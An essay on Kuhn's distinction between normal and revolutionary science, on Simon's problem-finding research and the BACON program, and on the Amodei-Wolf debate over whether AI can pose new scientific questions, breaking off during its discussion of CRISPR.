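# Finding Problems, Solving Problems, and Whether AI Can Do Revolutionary Science

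## Kuhn's two kinds of science, and what finding a problem means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer many hard questions that people put to them, including famous open problems in mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether these systems can pose questions that change a field.

Much of that disagreement uses the vocabulary of Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that there are two kinds of research. In normal science, which takes up most scientists' careers, people solve puzzles inside a framework they do not question. In revolutionary science, they replace that framework with another that is partly incompatible with it. Sceptics about AI usually accept that it can do normal science but doubt that it can do revolutionary science, so their case depends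 largely on what Kuhn meant by each and whether the distinction is sound.

### From Ptolemy to Copernicus

Kuhn's cycle starts with a paradigm, which means the shared theories, methods, standards and model solutions from which members of a field learn what counts as a problem and what counts as an answer. One example is Claudius Ptolemy's system of astronomy, which put a motionless Earth at the centre and used circles moving on circles to reproduce the planets' apparent motions. It predicted their positions better than any other ancient system. Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely (one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses), and in a 1969 postscript he distinguished two of them. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything a research community shares, including its laws, its values and its picture of what the world consists of. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a concrete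 solved problem that students work through and later imitate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions as one example.

Ptolemy's predictions never quite matched the best observations of the planets or of the precession of the equinoxes, a slow drift of the equinox points against the stars. For centuries, his successors' normal work was to shrink those gaps. Kuhn called such problems puzzles and compared them to jigsaws. The solver can assume that a solution exists, and rules limit which solutions count and how to reach them. A child who rearranges the pieces into a prettier picture has not solved the jigsaw. If an astronomer failed to remove a discrepancy, colleagues blamed the astronomer rather than the theory. Whether a problem is a puzzle doesn't depend on its importance. Kuhn thought that curing cancer might not be a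 puzzle, because nobody could be sure that a cure existed.

An anomaly is a result that the accepted framework should explain but does not. Every paradigm has some, and scientists mostly set them aside or deal with them later by ordinary means. Astronomers could always fix a given discrepancy in Ptolemy's system by adjusting one of its circles, but the system's complexity grew much faster than its accuracy, and correcting one error tended to produce another elsewhere.

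By the early sixteenth century, a growing number of Europe's best astronomers thought the Ptolemaic system was failing at its own traditional problems. Kuhn calls such a loss of confidence a crisis. In a crisis, scientists try conflicting repairs, versions of the theory multiply, and the rules of normal work loosen. Copernicus complained that his predecessors had assembled a monster out of well-drawn limbs from different bodies. Pressure from outside astronomy also contributed, since the demand for a better calendar made the problem of precession urgent.

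A crisis can end in revolution, as when Copernicus put the Sun near the centre and made the Earth a planet. Kuhn insisted that scientists drop a paradigm only for another one, after comparing both with nature and with each other, and never merely because facts contradict it. He used this to explain why Aristarchus of Samos failed to win acceptance for a Sun-centred system in the third century BC, when the Earth-centred system had no failures for a rival to repair. Some crises end without a revolution, because normal science solves the problem or the field leaves the problem for a later generation with better tools. Kuhn also held that narrow, conventional training prepares the way for revolutions, because people who know exactly what to expect are the ones who notice when it doesn't happen.

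A revolution in Kuhn's sense adds answers, as any large discovery does, but it also changes what a field asks and what it will accept as an answer. After Copernicus, astronomers had reason to build special telescopes to look for annual parallax, the small yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions that a moving Earth should produce. Ptolemy's system, in which the Earth stands still, predicted no such shift. Revolutions also make some questions disappear. Eighteenth-century chemists expected a theory to explain why metals resemble one another, and the theory of phlogiston, a supposed principle of combustibility, did. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory did not, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists stopped counting that sort of failure against a theory. They later took the question up again, which is one reason Kuhn denied that standards simply rise over time.

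This makes it hard to test a machine for revolutionary ability. A test needs a marking scheme written in advance, but on Kuhn's account a revolution changes the marking scheme too.

### Five criteria that do not settle the choice

If standards shift, it may seem that nothing governs the choice between an old theory and a new one. Kuhn denied this in a lecture of 1973, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, where he named five marks of a good theory:

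- **Accuracy:** its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- **Consistency:** it fits together internally and with other accepted theories.
- **Scope:** its consequences reach well beyond what its inventors built it to explain.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look isolated.
- **Fruitfulness:** it discloses new phenomena, or unnoticed relations among known ones.

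Kuhn agreed with the traditional view that scientists do and should use these criteria, but he denied that they work like a calculation. Reasonable people apply each one differently, and the criteria often conflict.

Kuhn again uses Copernicus as his example. The Ptolemaic and Copernican systems were equally accurate until Johannes Kepler drastically revised the Copernican one, more than sixty years after Copernicus died, and Kepler would never have done that work if he had not already preferred it on other grounds. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the motionless Earth was part of the physics that explained how stones fall and how water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Computing a planet's position on a given night took about the same amount of work in both. But to account for the rough shape of planetary motion, such as the way planets sometimes appear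 to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. The number of circles mattered a great deal to Kepler and Galileo, although working astronomers had more reason to care about the amount of computation, because they spent their days computing positions.

Kuhn concluded that the criteria function as values, and in the 1969 postscript he argued that disagreement over them is useful. Most anomalies yield to ordinary methods and most new theories are wrong, so if every scientist chased every anomaly, the community would get nothing done, and if nobody did, it would have few revolutions or none. When scientists judge differently, the community spreads the risk. I think this argument bears on AI, because a thousand copies of one system with the same leanings would not spread the risk as a thousand differing scientists do, unless somebody made them differ.

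### Objections to the two-way split

The philosopher Karl Popper, who thought scientists should try to refute their best theories, accepted that normal science exists but disliked it. *Ducks, rabbits, and normal science* (Mayo, 1996) describes him as aghast at what looked like a call to give up criticism. On Popper's view, a single reproducible result that contradicts a theory is enough to reject it. Following this rule can lead scientists to reject a good theory. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, his theory gave only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth. Some people proposed changing the law of gravitation, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply it. Popper's complaint is about how much normal science is worth, so it doesn't undermine Kuhn's distinction between normal and revolutionary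 science.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science and mathematics, instead described science as a contest among research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions that its members protect by adjusting less central ones. A programme is progressing while the adjustments lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating when they only explain away failures. On this view, Kuhn's normal science is a programme that happens to have no serious rival, and scientists can have good reasons to leave it without waiting for a collective crisis. Lakatos accused Kuhn of turning theory change into mob psychology, and Kuhn set out to answer the accusation in his lecture. Despite this dispute, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* presents their views as closely related.

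Stephen Toulmin made the most damaging objection, arguing in *Does the Distinction between Normal and Revolutionary Science Hold Water?* that the difference is one of degree. His chapter appeared in 1970 in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which grew out of a 1965 London colloquium. He pointed out that many physicists had careers spanning the years from 1890 to 1930, and that those who moved from Newton's physics to Einstein's could later explain their reasons and did not report a conversion. Toulmin also compared Kuhn's account with catastrophism in geology. Georges Cuvier had explained breaks in the fossil record by catastrophes beyond natural explanation. His follower Louis Agassiz found that he needed more and more catastrophes, each of them smaller, until they looked like ordinary geological events and normal and catastrophic change could no longer be told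 apart. Toulmin thought Kuhn's distinction was failing in the same way, because once small revolutions happen all the time, they are simply the variations from which a field selects.

Kuhn moved partly in that direction. In the postscript, he defined a revolution as a reconstruction of a group's commitments, and allowed that the group might have fewer than twenty-five people and that nobody outside it might notice. He now considered crisis a usual but not a necessary prelude to a revolution. A crisis could also come from a neighbouring field, through a new instrument such as the electron microscope.

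I think Toulmin is right that there is no sharp boundary between normal and revolutionary science. Scholars still dispute whether any revolution in the strict Kuhnian sense has ever taken place, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009), though most accept that some developments have transformed their fields. We can therefore assess AI without waiting for a discovery on the scale of Copernicus's, by taking a modest episode and asking how much of what a group of specialists took for granted had to change. The claim that "AI can only do normal science" is also weaker than it sounds, since on this view normal science shades into revolutionary science.

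### Problems with and without structure

Kuhn wrote about scientific communities. To describe what one scientist or one program does, it is more useful to distinguish problem-solving from problem-finding. Problem-solving means answering a question that somebody has already stated, where there is a known way to recognise success. Problem-finding means noticing, choosing and formulating a question worth working on, before anyone has fixed a method.

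Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and founder of AI research, provided the usual way to sharpen the contrast. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six features of a well-structured problem. First, there is a definite test for a proposed solution, and a machine could apply it. Second, one can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. Third, one can represent the moves from state to state. Fourth, one can represent any knowledge the solver might pick up along the way. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the real world, the representation captures the relevant laws of nature with complete accuracy. Sixth, all this takes a practical amount of computation. An ill-structured problem lacks one or more of these features.

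An architect designing an original house lacks nearly all of them. There is no definite test for a good design, and a new idea could extend any list of permissible materials (Simon mentions ice and camel hides). Drawings and models predict the finished building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked. Even proving a theorem in formal logic can be ill-structured. A program can check the proof, but a good prover may borrow an analogy from another theorem or restate the problem in a different language, and then the relevant knowledge goes beyond any limits set in advance. Simon concluded that the problems we call well-structured are nearly all ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a solver.

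Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, use this distinction to mark where AI falls short. They argue that current systems do well at well-structured tasks, but that breakthroughs tend to come from problem-finding, which is frequently ill-structured and where experienced researchers report that AI often disappoints. Simon drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same distinction. He saw no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and no reason to think that a machine would need some unknown kind of process for the ill-structured ones. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) went further and treated formulating a problem as another search, through a space of possible problems.

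We cannot decide between these views by definition, and psychologists have run experiments on the question. But Simon granted that much of the effort in solving a problem goes into structuring it. So when a machine solves a hard problem, we should ask how much of the structuring people had done before it started.

### What the machines learn from

Most of the systems in dispute are language models. A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It can write an essay, a proof or a computer program by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Billions of adjustable numbers inside the model determine those probabilities.

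A model's training data are the books, web pages, scientific papers and code it learns to predict, as engineers repeatedly adjust its numbers to correct its predictions. Kuhn complained in 1962 that textbooks display finished achievements and give a misleading idea of the research behind them. A model inherits that slant to some extent, because its training data contain many more polished answers than accounts of how people came to ask the questions.

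Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is cheapest and most reliable when a computer can do the scoring, as with a proof checker or software tests. Such tasks meet Simon's first condition. Developers can also use human or AI judges for looser tasks, but the model then learns to satisfy the judge, whose standards may be the ones a new idea would overturn.

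Forecasters use "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the economy or the pace of science on the scale of the industrial revolution. Many forecasts predict that AI will reach this point partly by speeding up AI research. These forecasts therefore depend on whether that research needs new questions and frameworks, and whether AI can supply them.

### Four acts

People who ask whether AI can "find problems" or "do revolutionary science" may mean any of four things, and a scientist can do one without the others.

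Finding a problem can mean choosing among known problems, where the skill lies in judging which one is worth pursuing. For example, a few medieval Islamic chemists knew that some metals gain weight when roasted, but for centuries most chemists thought this unimportant. By 1772, better balances and new work on gases had made the weight gain a pressing problem, and Lavoisier was among those who made it central to their research.

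Formulating a new problem is different, because nobody has it on a list. Simon gives an example from his own experience. As a student in Chicago in 1935, he looked at how Milwaukee divided its recreation money between maintaining playgrounds and paying activity leaders. Economics had taught him that the city should divide the money so that the next dollar would do equal good in either place. No one there was thinking that way, and he could not see how anyone could. This led him to ask how people reason when the conditions for textbook rationality are not met, and he was still thinking about it fifty-two years later. He noted that without the economics he would have found the officials' behaviour entirely natural.

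A scientist may also have to invent a concept, sometimes while working on somebody else's problem. Ohm's law relates the current in a wire to the voltage and the resistance. Kuhn observed that the law could not have been right if "current" and "resistance" had kept their earlier meanings, and he thought this was why it met such strong opposition.

The last act is rejecting an assumption, as Copernicus did with the motionless Earth. Aristarchus had rejected it eighteen centuries earlier, so rejecting an assumption is not enough to make a revolution. It is also not always a good idea. Newton's theory long gave the wrong speed for sound and the wrong motion for Mercury, and physicists lived with both errors without seriously doubting the theory. Experiments on heat, done for another purpose, resolved the error about sound and left Newton's laws in place. The error about Mercury was resolved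 only when Einstein replaced Newton's account of gravity.

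## Art students, a law-finding program, and whether finding problems is a separate ability

The best-known evidence that problem-finding is a separate ability comes from art students. In 1964, the psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels asked 31 students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago to draw a still life. Each student came alone to a studio with 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism, and had one hour to choose some of them, arrange them on an empty table and draw them. According to Keith Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, about half the students chose quickly, sketched an outline and spent the remaining time developing it. The others turned objects over, rearranged them, erased and started again, and some kept experimenting for as long as 50 minutes.

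Fayena Tawil (2007), in *A Problem Solving Approach to Understanding Thought Processes in a Creative Task*, explains how the researchers turned this behaviour into a problem-finding score. They recorded how many objects a student handled, how unusual the objects were and how long the student handled them, mostly before any drawing began. Art critics then judged the drawings. Students with higher problem-finding scores tended to make drawings that the critics rated as more original and of higher quality.

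Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them and asked about gallery shows, dealers, sales and museum purchases. Sawyer reports that those who had explored more at art school were far more successful, and that eight of the 11 with the lowest problem-finding scores had left art. The researchers had also tested the students' divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. According to *Expertise in Musical Improvisation and Creativity*, those scores did not correlate with later success, so a general ability to produce ideas probably doesn't explain the result.

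Thirty-one is a small sample, however. If a study of that size finds a correlation of 0.5, the usual 95 per cent interval for the true value runs from about 0.18 to 0.73, or from a slight link to a strong one. Even with more students, the follow-up would not show that exploring caused success, because students who cared more about art may have both explored for longer in the studio and put up with a badly paid career.

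Later studies gave mixed results. Moore found in 1985 that student writers who explored more produced better-rated work. But in Dudek and Côté's 1994 study of art students making collages, the amount of exploring beforehand didn't correlate with quality or originality, while the effort spent on making the collage did. *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools many others) that found a significant positive correlation between problem-finding and creativity, about as large as the one between divergent thinking and creative achievement. So the link seems real, but problem-finding is not an unusually strong predictor of creativity.

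How much of this carries over to science is less clear. Critics and galleries value originality for its own sake, whereas a scientist can ask an original question that leads nowhere. The students could also draw whatever they liked, while a scientist doing normal science gets most puzzles from the field. Even some revolutionary work starts from other people's questions. Herbert Simon pointed out that Newton got the problem of universal gravitation from his contemporaries, who admired him for solving it.

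### Does finding a problem need a special faculty?

Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels drew a much broader conclusion than their data required. Their 1976 book on the study, *The Creative Vision*, calls the ability to formulate problems "a faculty of a different order" and places it closer than reason to the deeper layers of a person. In *Encontrar problemas y creatividad*, a Spanish translation of a chapter from the book, Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi (1984) distinguish presented problems, which are already formulated, from discovered problems, which someone must first notice. They argue that an artist begins with a vague tension, such as mixed feelings about a parent, and works creatively by turning it into a definite problem. They also think people look for problems even when all their bodily needs are met. In their view, this sets human minds apart from information-processing mechanisms that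 stay idle until triggered.

Simon denied that finding problems requires a special faculty. Hayes (1990), in *Cognitive Processes in Creativity*, calls this the "nothing special" position. It holds that creative work uses the same processes as everyday problem-solving, chiefly heuristic search, which means using rules of thumb to guide which possibilities to try. Simon compared finding a problem to seeing gold in the rocks while gathering wildflowers. The walker only has to be open to distraction. In the same way, a scientist often finds one problem while trying to solve another, because something surprising draws attention to it. Simon thought a machine could do this too. He and Deepak Kulkarni had written KEKADA, a program that simulated how the biochemist Hans Krebs discovered the way the body makes urea. KEKADA generated expectations about experiments and, when a result violated one,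 searched for explanations.

Surprise helps a scientist notice a possible problem, but it doesn't settle whether the problem deserves years of work. Hayes gives the example of Ivan Pavlov, who was studying digestion when his dogs began to salivate before the food reached their mouths, which spoiled his experiment. His colleagues advised him not to pursue the early salivation, but he dropped his original project and went on to discover the conditioned reflex. They presumably found the dogs' behaviour as unexpected as he did, but disagreed with him about whether it was worth studying.

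Much of the dispute over whether finding problems is a "separate" ability comes from the ambiguity of that word. It could mean that some people are good at finding problems without being equally good at solving them, which the art study modestly supports. It could also mean that finding problems requires a different kind of mental process, which Simon denied. Both sides could be right, because people could be better at one task than the other even if both use the same kind of process.

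Fayena Tawil looked at the processes directly by asking 23 art students and 23 non-artists to think aloud while drawing from an array of 30 objects. Both groups set goals, planned and checked their progress. The artists talked more about what they might do with the objects, and as the drawing went on they stood back to assess it more often. This fits Simon's view that experts use ordinary processes in different proportions, although people thinking aloud can report only what they can put into words.

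### How BACON found Kepler's third law

Simon's strongest evidence was a series of programs called BACON, written by Pat Langley and named after Francis Bacon, who wanted scientists to build their theories up from observations. Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, describe the fourth version. BACON takes a table of measurements and looks for a combination of the columns that has the same value in every row. Three of its rules do most of the work:

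- If a quantity has the same value in every row, propose that as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, compute their product.

The program treats each ratio or product as a new column and applies the same rules to it. This is enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to its period (P), the time it takes to complete an orbit. In the table below, D is in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun and P is in years.

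| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.809 | 1.229 | 0.994 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.438 | 2.280 | 1.000 |

Neither D nor P is constant, but they rise together, so BACON computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those as well. The product, D³/P², is close to 1 for all three planets. The figure for Mars is slightly off because the inputs are rounded, but BACON can ignore such small errors. The result is Kepler's law that the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance.

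BACON can also use one law to find a more general one. For a gas, it first holds the amount and temperature fixed and finds that pressure times volume is constant, which is Boyle's law. It then treats that constant as a measurement and finds how it changes with temperature. Repeating this step while varying the amount of gas gives the ideal gas law.

BACON's treatment of Ohm's law comes closer to inventing a concept. The researchers gave the program only the names of some batteries and wires and the current that flowed for each pairing. BACON introduced two quantities it had not been given, assigning each wire a number that physicists call its conductance (the reciprocal of resistance) and each battery a number that they call its voltage. It then found that multiplying the two gives the current.

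### Who chose the columns?

The obvious objection is that people did the hard part before the program started. Hayes, who was sympathetic to Simon's approach, remarked that if a person made a discovery the way BACON did, it would still be interesting to ask what led them to examine those data.

In the Kepler case, people had done a lot before the program started. It received two columns of numbers, so at the start it had only one pair to compare. With twenty columns, it would have had 190. The columns also depended on Copernicus's revolution. An astronomer who used Ptolemy's system would have had no reason to tabulate each planet's distance from the Sun or to include the Earth among the planets. BACON also received the sines of the angles when it found the law of refraction, which describes how light bends as it passes from air into water. A person who starts with the measured angles still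 has to think of taking their sines.

The data were also very tidy. Simon and colleagues describe their planetary table as one that Kepler might have gathered. But in their units, the five planets other than the Earth all give a constant of 7.500 to four figures, while the Earth gives 7.496, so someone seems to have calculated those entries from the law. The researchers admit that this version of BACON cannot handle large irregularities or withdraw a generalisation that went too far. They also knew that each table contained a law, so they knew the search was worth running.

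Simon answered that every discovery is incremental. Kepler did not invent astronomy, and a theory of discovery should start from what the scientist already had and explain the next step. Simon also accepted that scientists do many other things, such as choosing problems, inventing instruments and finding new ways to represent a phenomenon. He expected each of these to be a search that another program could carry out.

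This is a fair answer to the objection that BACON didn't do what Kepler did, since Kepler inherited his columns of data too. But it doesn't show that programs could do the whole chain of steps. Simon and his colleagues simulated separate steps, and they chose the starting point and rules for each one already knowing what had been discovered.

Simon's recollections of his own research show how much can happen before a BACON-like search begins. He compared the search for laws to a recipe for rabbit stew that starts by telling the cook to catch a rabbit. He wrote that he had come across data that seemed to call for a formula only once in his life. The data were word counts. In a typical book, about half of the different words occur once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times. He probably first saw such figures around 1936, and in 1954 he found that the formula 1/(i(i+1)) gives the share of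 words that occur i times. He then explained it by picturing a cascade of pools, each filling from the one above as fast as it drains into the one below. He said that finding the formula had been a BACON-like process, but he could not say where the idea of the cascade had come from.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in a chapter about Simon, propose that scientists also sometimes take new theories from their tools. They argue that Simon and Allen Newell came to see thinking as computation because they had worked with computers, and that this conflicts with Simon's account of discovery as driven by data. Simon's recollections partly support them, since he wrote that the arrival of the digital computer motivated his group to study human thinking. BACON has no rule for treating a new machine as a possible model of something else.

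Experts mostly recognise a familiar situation and apply a powerful method, while novices search by trial and error. Simon and his colleagues argued that Kuhn's normal science resembles expert work and his revolutionary science resembles novice work, because nobody is an expert in an unexplored field. BACON's general-purpose rules are a novice's methods. But BACON applied them in fields that experts had already explored, so its successes are weak evidence of how well the rules would work in an unexplored one.

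### The easy problem and the hard problem

Programs that look for equations in data have improved enormously since BACON, but people still mostly supply the question. In 2024, Battleday and Gershman called solving a well-defined question the "easy problem" of AI for science and coming up with a new question the "hard problem." A question that is easy in this sense can still go unsolved for a century. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues, as Ting and colleagues do, that current systems succeed on problems that humans have already structured for them.

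According to Aguilar and Aguirre's *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025), Battleday and Gershman think that posing a problem requires specifying a domain (the phenomena a theory should explain) and constraints (the properties the theory must have). In their view, this is partly a matter of taste and style.

In Kepler's case, the domain is the planets that circle the Sun, and the constraint is that some formula in D and P should have the same value for all of them. Once somebody has specified both, BACON needs only three multiplications and divisions. A small change to the domain makes the search fail. If the table also included the Moon, with its distance from the Earth and its period of about 27 days, its D³/P² would be about three millionths instead of 1, and the program would find no constant. Explaining both values required Newton's theory, which takes into account the mass of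 the body at the centre.

If posing a problem means specifying a domain and a set of constraints, finding problems looks computable in principle. Someone could write both in a formal language, and a program could generate every possible combination, shortest first, eventually listing every question the language can express. This is a weak result because nearly all of those questions would be worthless. The program would still need a way to identify the ones that deserve attention before anyone spent years trying to answer them.

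Aguilar and Aguirre tried to make the generating step less blind. They used type theory, a branch of logic that assigns each expression a type and allows only certain combinations. If someone asks what time it is, "2 PM" may be wrong, but it is the right type of answer, while "a burrito" is not. They treated some ways of forming concepts, such as drawing a distinction or keeping one property while changing another, as rules that operate on types. They then reconstructed the reasoning that led Einstein to conclude that time is relative, and wrote a program that follows the same path by reversing the roles of an assumption and a conclusion. They showed that a conceptual step of this kind can be written down precisely enough for a machine to carry it out. But like Simon's group, they worked backwards from a success, so they already knew which of a physicist's thousands of assumptions to reverse.

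So the open question is mostly how to rank problems. Surprise is one possible test, and KEKADA shows that a program can compute it, but every field has more anomalies than its members can follow up. Training a model on human judgements of which questions are promising would capture some of the taste that Battleday and Gershman mention. But a model trained on the judgements of Pavlov's colleagues would have learned to ignore his dogs salivating before they were fed.

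Language models may already lean towards the conventional choice. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* reports an experiment in which 12 leading models from four providers tended to produce similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. Agreement is not always a bad sign. At least three other people found much the same explanation as Simon for the kind of pattern he saw in word frequencies, because the data supported it. But the models also converged on open-ended tasks, where the data constrain the answer much less, and their similar training is a more likely cause of that agreement.

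## Amodei's "country of geniuses" and Wolf's "yes-men on servers"

The worry that language models favour conventional ideas became a public argument in March 2025, when Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model distributor Hugging Face, predicted in *The Einstein AI model* that AI would produce "yes-men on servers" rather than great scientists. He was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* had forecast in October 2024 that AI could make a century of progress in biology in five to ten years.

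### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing. It can do anything a person working remotely can do, spend days or weeks on a task without supervision, and direct laboratory equipment or human staff. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought powerful AI might exist as early as 2026, but he set the timing aside and asked what would happen in the five to ten years after it arrived.

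Amodei assumes the abilities that sceptics doubt, and does not argue that current training methods will produce them. In a footnote, he includes creativity in what he means by intelligence, and he later describes the AI as a virtual biologist that invents new methods as well as analysing data. Yet the examples in his definition are tasks that somebody assigns, such as proving an unsolved theorem or writing a difficult program, and he compares the AI to a smart employee who asks for clarification when necessary. The definition does not require the AI to come up with its own questions.

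Amodei argued that even a country of geniuses would not transform the world overnight. He asked how much more intelligence helps when other things stay fixed, much as economists ask how much one more worker adds to output when the number of machines stays the same. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to run one after another. Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so a huge increase in computing power extends forecasts only slightly. Laws and habits also slow progress, and nobody can get round the laws of physics. He expected AI to find ways past some of these limits over time, for example by replacing an animal experiment with one in a dish. Some readers thought he was too cautious, because AI that had matched human researchers would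 probably go on to far surpass them.

Amodei still expected biology to speed up about tenfold, because he thinks roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of his examples are tools, such as CRISPR gene editing, which lets biologists change a chosen stretch of DNA, and optogenetics, which makes a nerve cell fire when light shines on it. Only a couple are ideas, such as the germ theory of disease. He argues that a shortage of talent limits how many of these discoveries are made. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come years earlier, and many began as small projects that few people thought promising, so a lack of money was not the main obstacle. Most don't depend on one another, so copies of an AI could pursue many at once.

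Progress at ten times the usual rate for five to ten years would give Amodei's 50 to 100 years of progress, but only if the rest of biology speeds up along with the major discoveries. If major discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times faster while everything else keeps its old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times faster, and a decade brings 55 years of progress instead of 100. Amodei answers that the rest of biology mostly follows from the major discoveries. His evidence that talent is the bottleneck is also weaker than it looks. Scientists who succeed once get better laboratories and students, which helps them succeed again. People also remember the small, unfashionable projects that worked and forget the ones that failed.

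In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a sequel to the first essay. He repeated his definition almost word for word but wrote mainly about the dangers. He warned that such AI might be the most serious national security threat in a century (Fortune, 2026), and he thought the technology could be one or two years away.

Amodei's view changed most on AI that builds better AI. In 2024, he put this in a footnote and expected it to have less effect than readers might imagine, because slow experiments and other limits would still apply. By 2026, AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought one generation of models might be building the next by itself within one or two years. He also thought AI was improving fairly evenly in every respect, so its uneven strengths might not matter in the end. If he is right, a weakness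 at asking questions should not last long.

### Good students

Wolf bases his argument partly on his own experience. He got top marks at school, entered a leading French engineering school and was good at predicting exam questions. When he began a doctorate, he was shocked to find he was a mediocre researcher. He could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book, apart from minor variations, and he found it hard to doubt what he had learned.

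Wolf concludes that great scientists are more than very good students, because they ask the right questions and challenge what they have been taught. He argues that AI developers are building good students, because they measure progress with tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with definite answers, and train models to be helpful assistants, which rewards compliance. He therefore expects current methods to produce no scientific revolutions, however well the models do in exams. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that leading models' scores on that exam rose from below 10 per cent in early 2025 to above 40 per cent by mid-2026, which is compatible with Wolf's argument.

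Wolf misstates some of Amodei's position. He attributes the phrase "country of Einsteins" to Amodei, but Amodei wrote about geniuses and set the standard at Nobel Prize winners, most of whom are not Einsteins. Wolf also writes as if Amodei had forecast a century of discoveries across all of science within a few years, but the forecast covered biology, medicine and neuroscience. Both men could therefore be right if new tools drive most progress in biology, because a century's worth of tools could arrive without a revolution like Einstein's.

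Amodei and Wolf do agree that rare breakthroughs account for most progress. Wolf calls these breakthroughs paradigm shifts, estimates that one or two happen each year, and includes CRISPR gene editing among them. He uses the term much more loosely than Kuhn did, because he applies it to any invention that is important enough.

Wolf describes what language models do instead as "manifold filling". A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly in many dimensions. If each known fact is a point on such a surface, the model fills in the gaps between the points and never leaves the surface. But nobody has said how to tell whether a new idea fills a gap or leaves the surface. Every theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, so by one standard all of mathematics is gap-filling. By the same standard, so is the CRISPR example, which joined a known bacterial mechanism to a known goal.

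### Move 37

People who thought AI had already shown originality often pointed to a game of Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game, which it won, looked like a mistake to expert commentators. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would play the move at about one in ten thousand.

Wolf calls this a straight-A student's answer to a question already set by the rules of Go. He thinks a breakthrough on Einstein's level would be more like inventing Go. He repeated the comparison in June 2025, saying that the equivalent in science is asking truly original questions (Fortune, 2025). That month he also applied it to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. According to Newcomer's *Novelty and Discovery* (2025), he thought it explores possibilities without inventing a new way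 to play.

Wolf is right that AlphaGo did not find a problem. People supplied the game, and its rules determined who won. But move 37 counts against his claim about obedience. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players, then played against versions of itself and learned from wins and losses. It ended up contradicting the experts it had first copied, because the training rewarded winning regardless of whether experts approved. So a system trained on human work can reject human assumptions when something other than human opinion determines success. In most of science, experiments could do this, but they are slower and harder to interpret than a game of Go.

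### Einstein's exam and the history of CRISPR

The examples Wolf uses to support his view of genius are weaker than he suggests. Einstein did fail his first attempt at the entrance exam for the polytechnic in Zurich (now ETH), but he was 16, about two years younger than the usual age. He did very well in mathematics and physics and failed because of the general subjects. He got in after a year at a Swiss school. He was an uneven student, but he was already outstanding in physics, the subject he later changed.

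Barbara McClintock, whom Wolf mentions because critics called her thinking weird, had also mastered her field's ordinary work. The US National Academy of Sciences elected her in 1944 for her research on maize chromosomes. Several years later, she presented her evidence that genes can move within chromosomes, and it puzzled other scientists.

Wolf writes that Copernicus went against all the knowledge of his day, or in machine-learning terms, against his whole training dataset. But Copernicus said in his preface that he had searched the ancient authors and found several who thought the Earth moved. The idea was in his training data as a minority opinion. He added the mathematical work that turned it into a rival to Ptolemy's system.

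CRISPR is the most important example because both men rely on it. Wolf says scientists had regarded it as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, and that it took 25 years for anyone to propose using it to edit genes. Amodei tells nearly the same story to argue that a clever person could have made the discovery much earlier.

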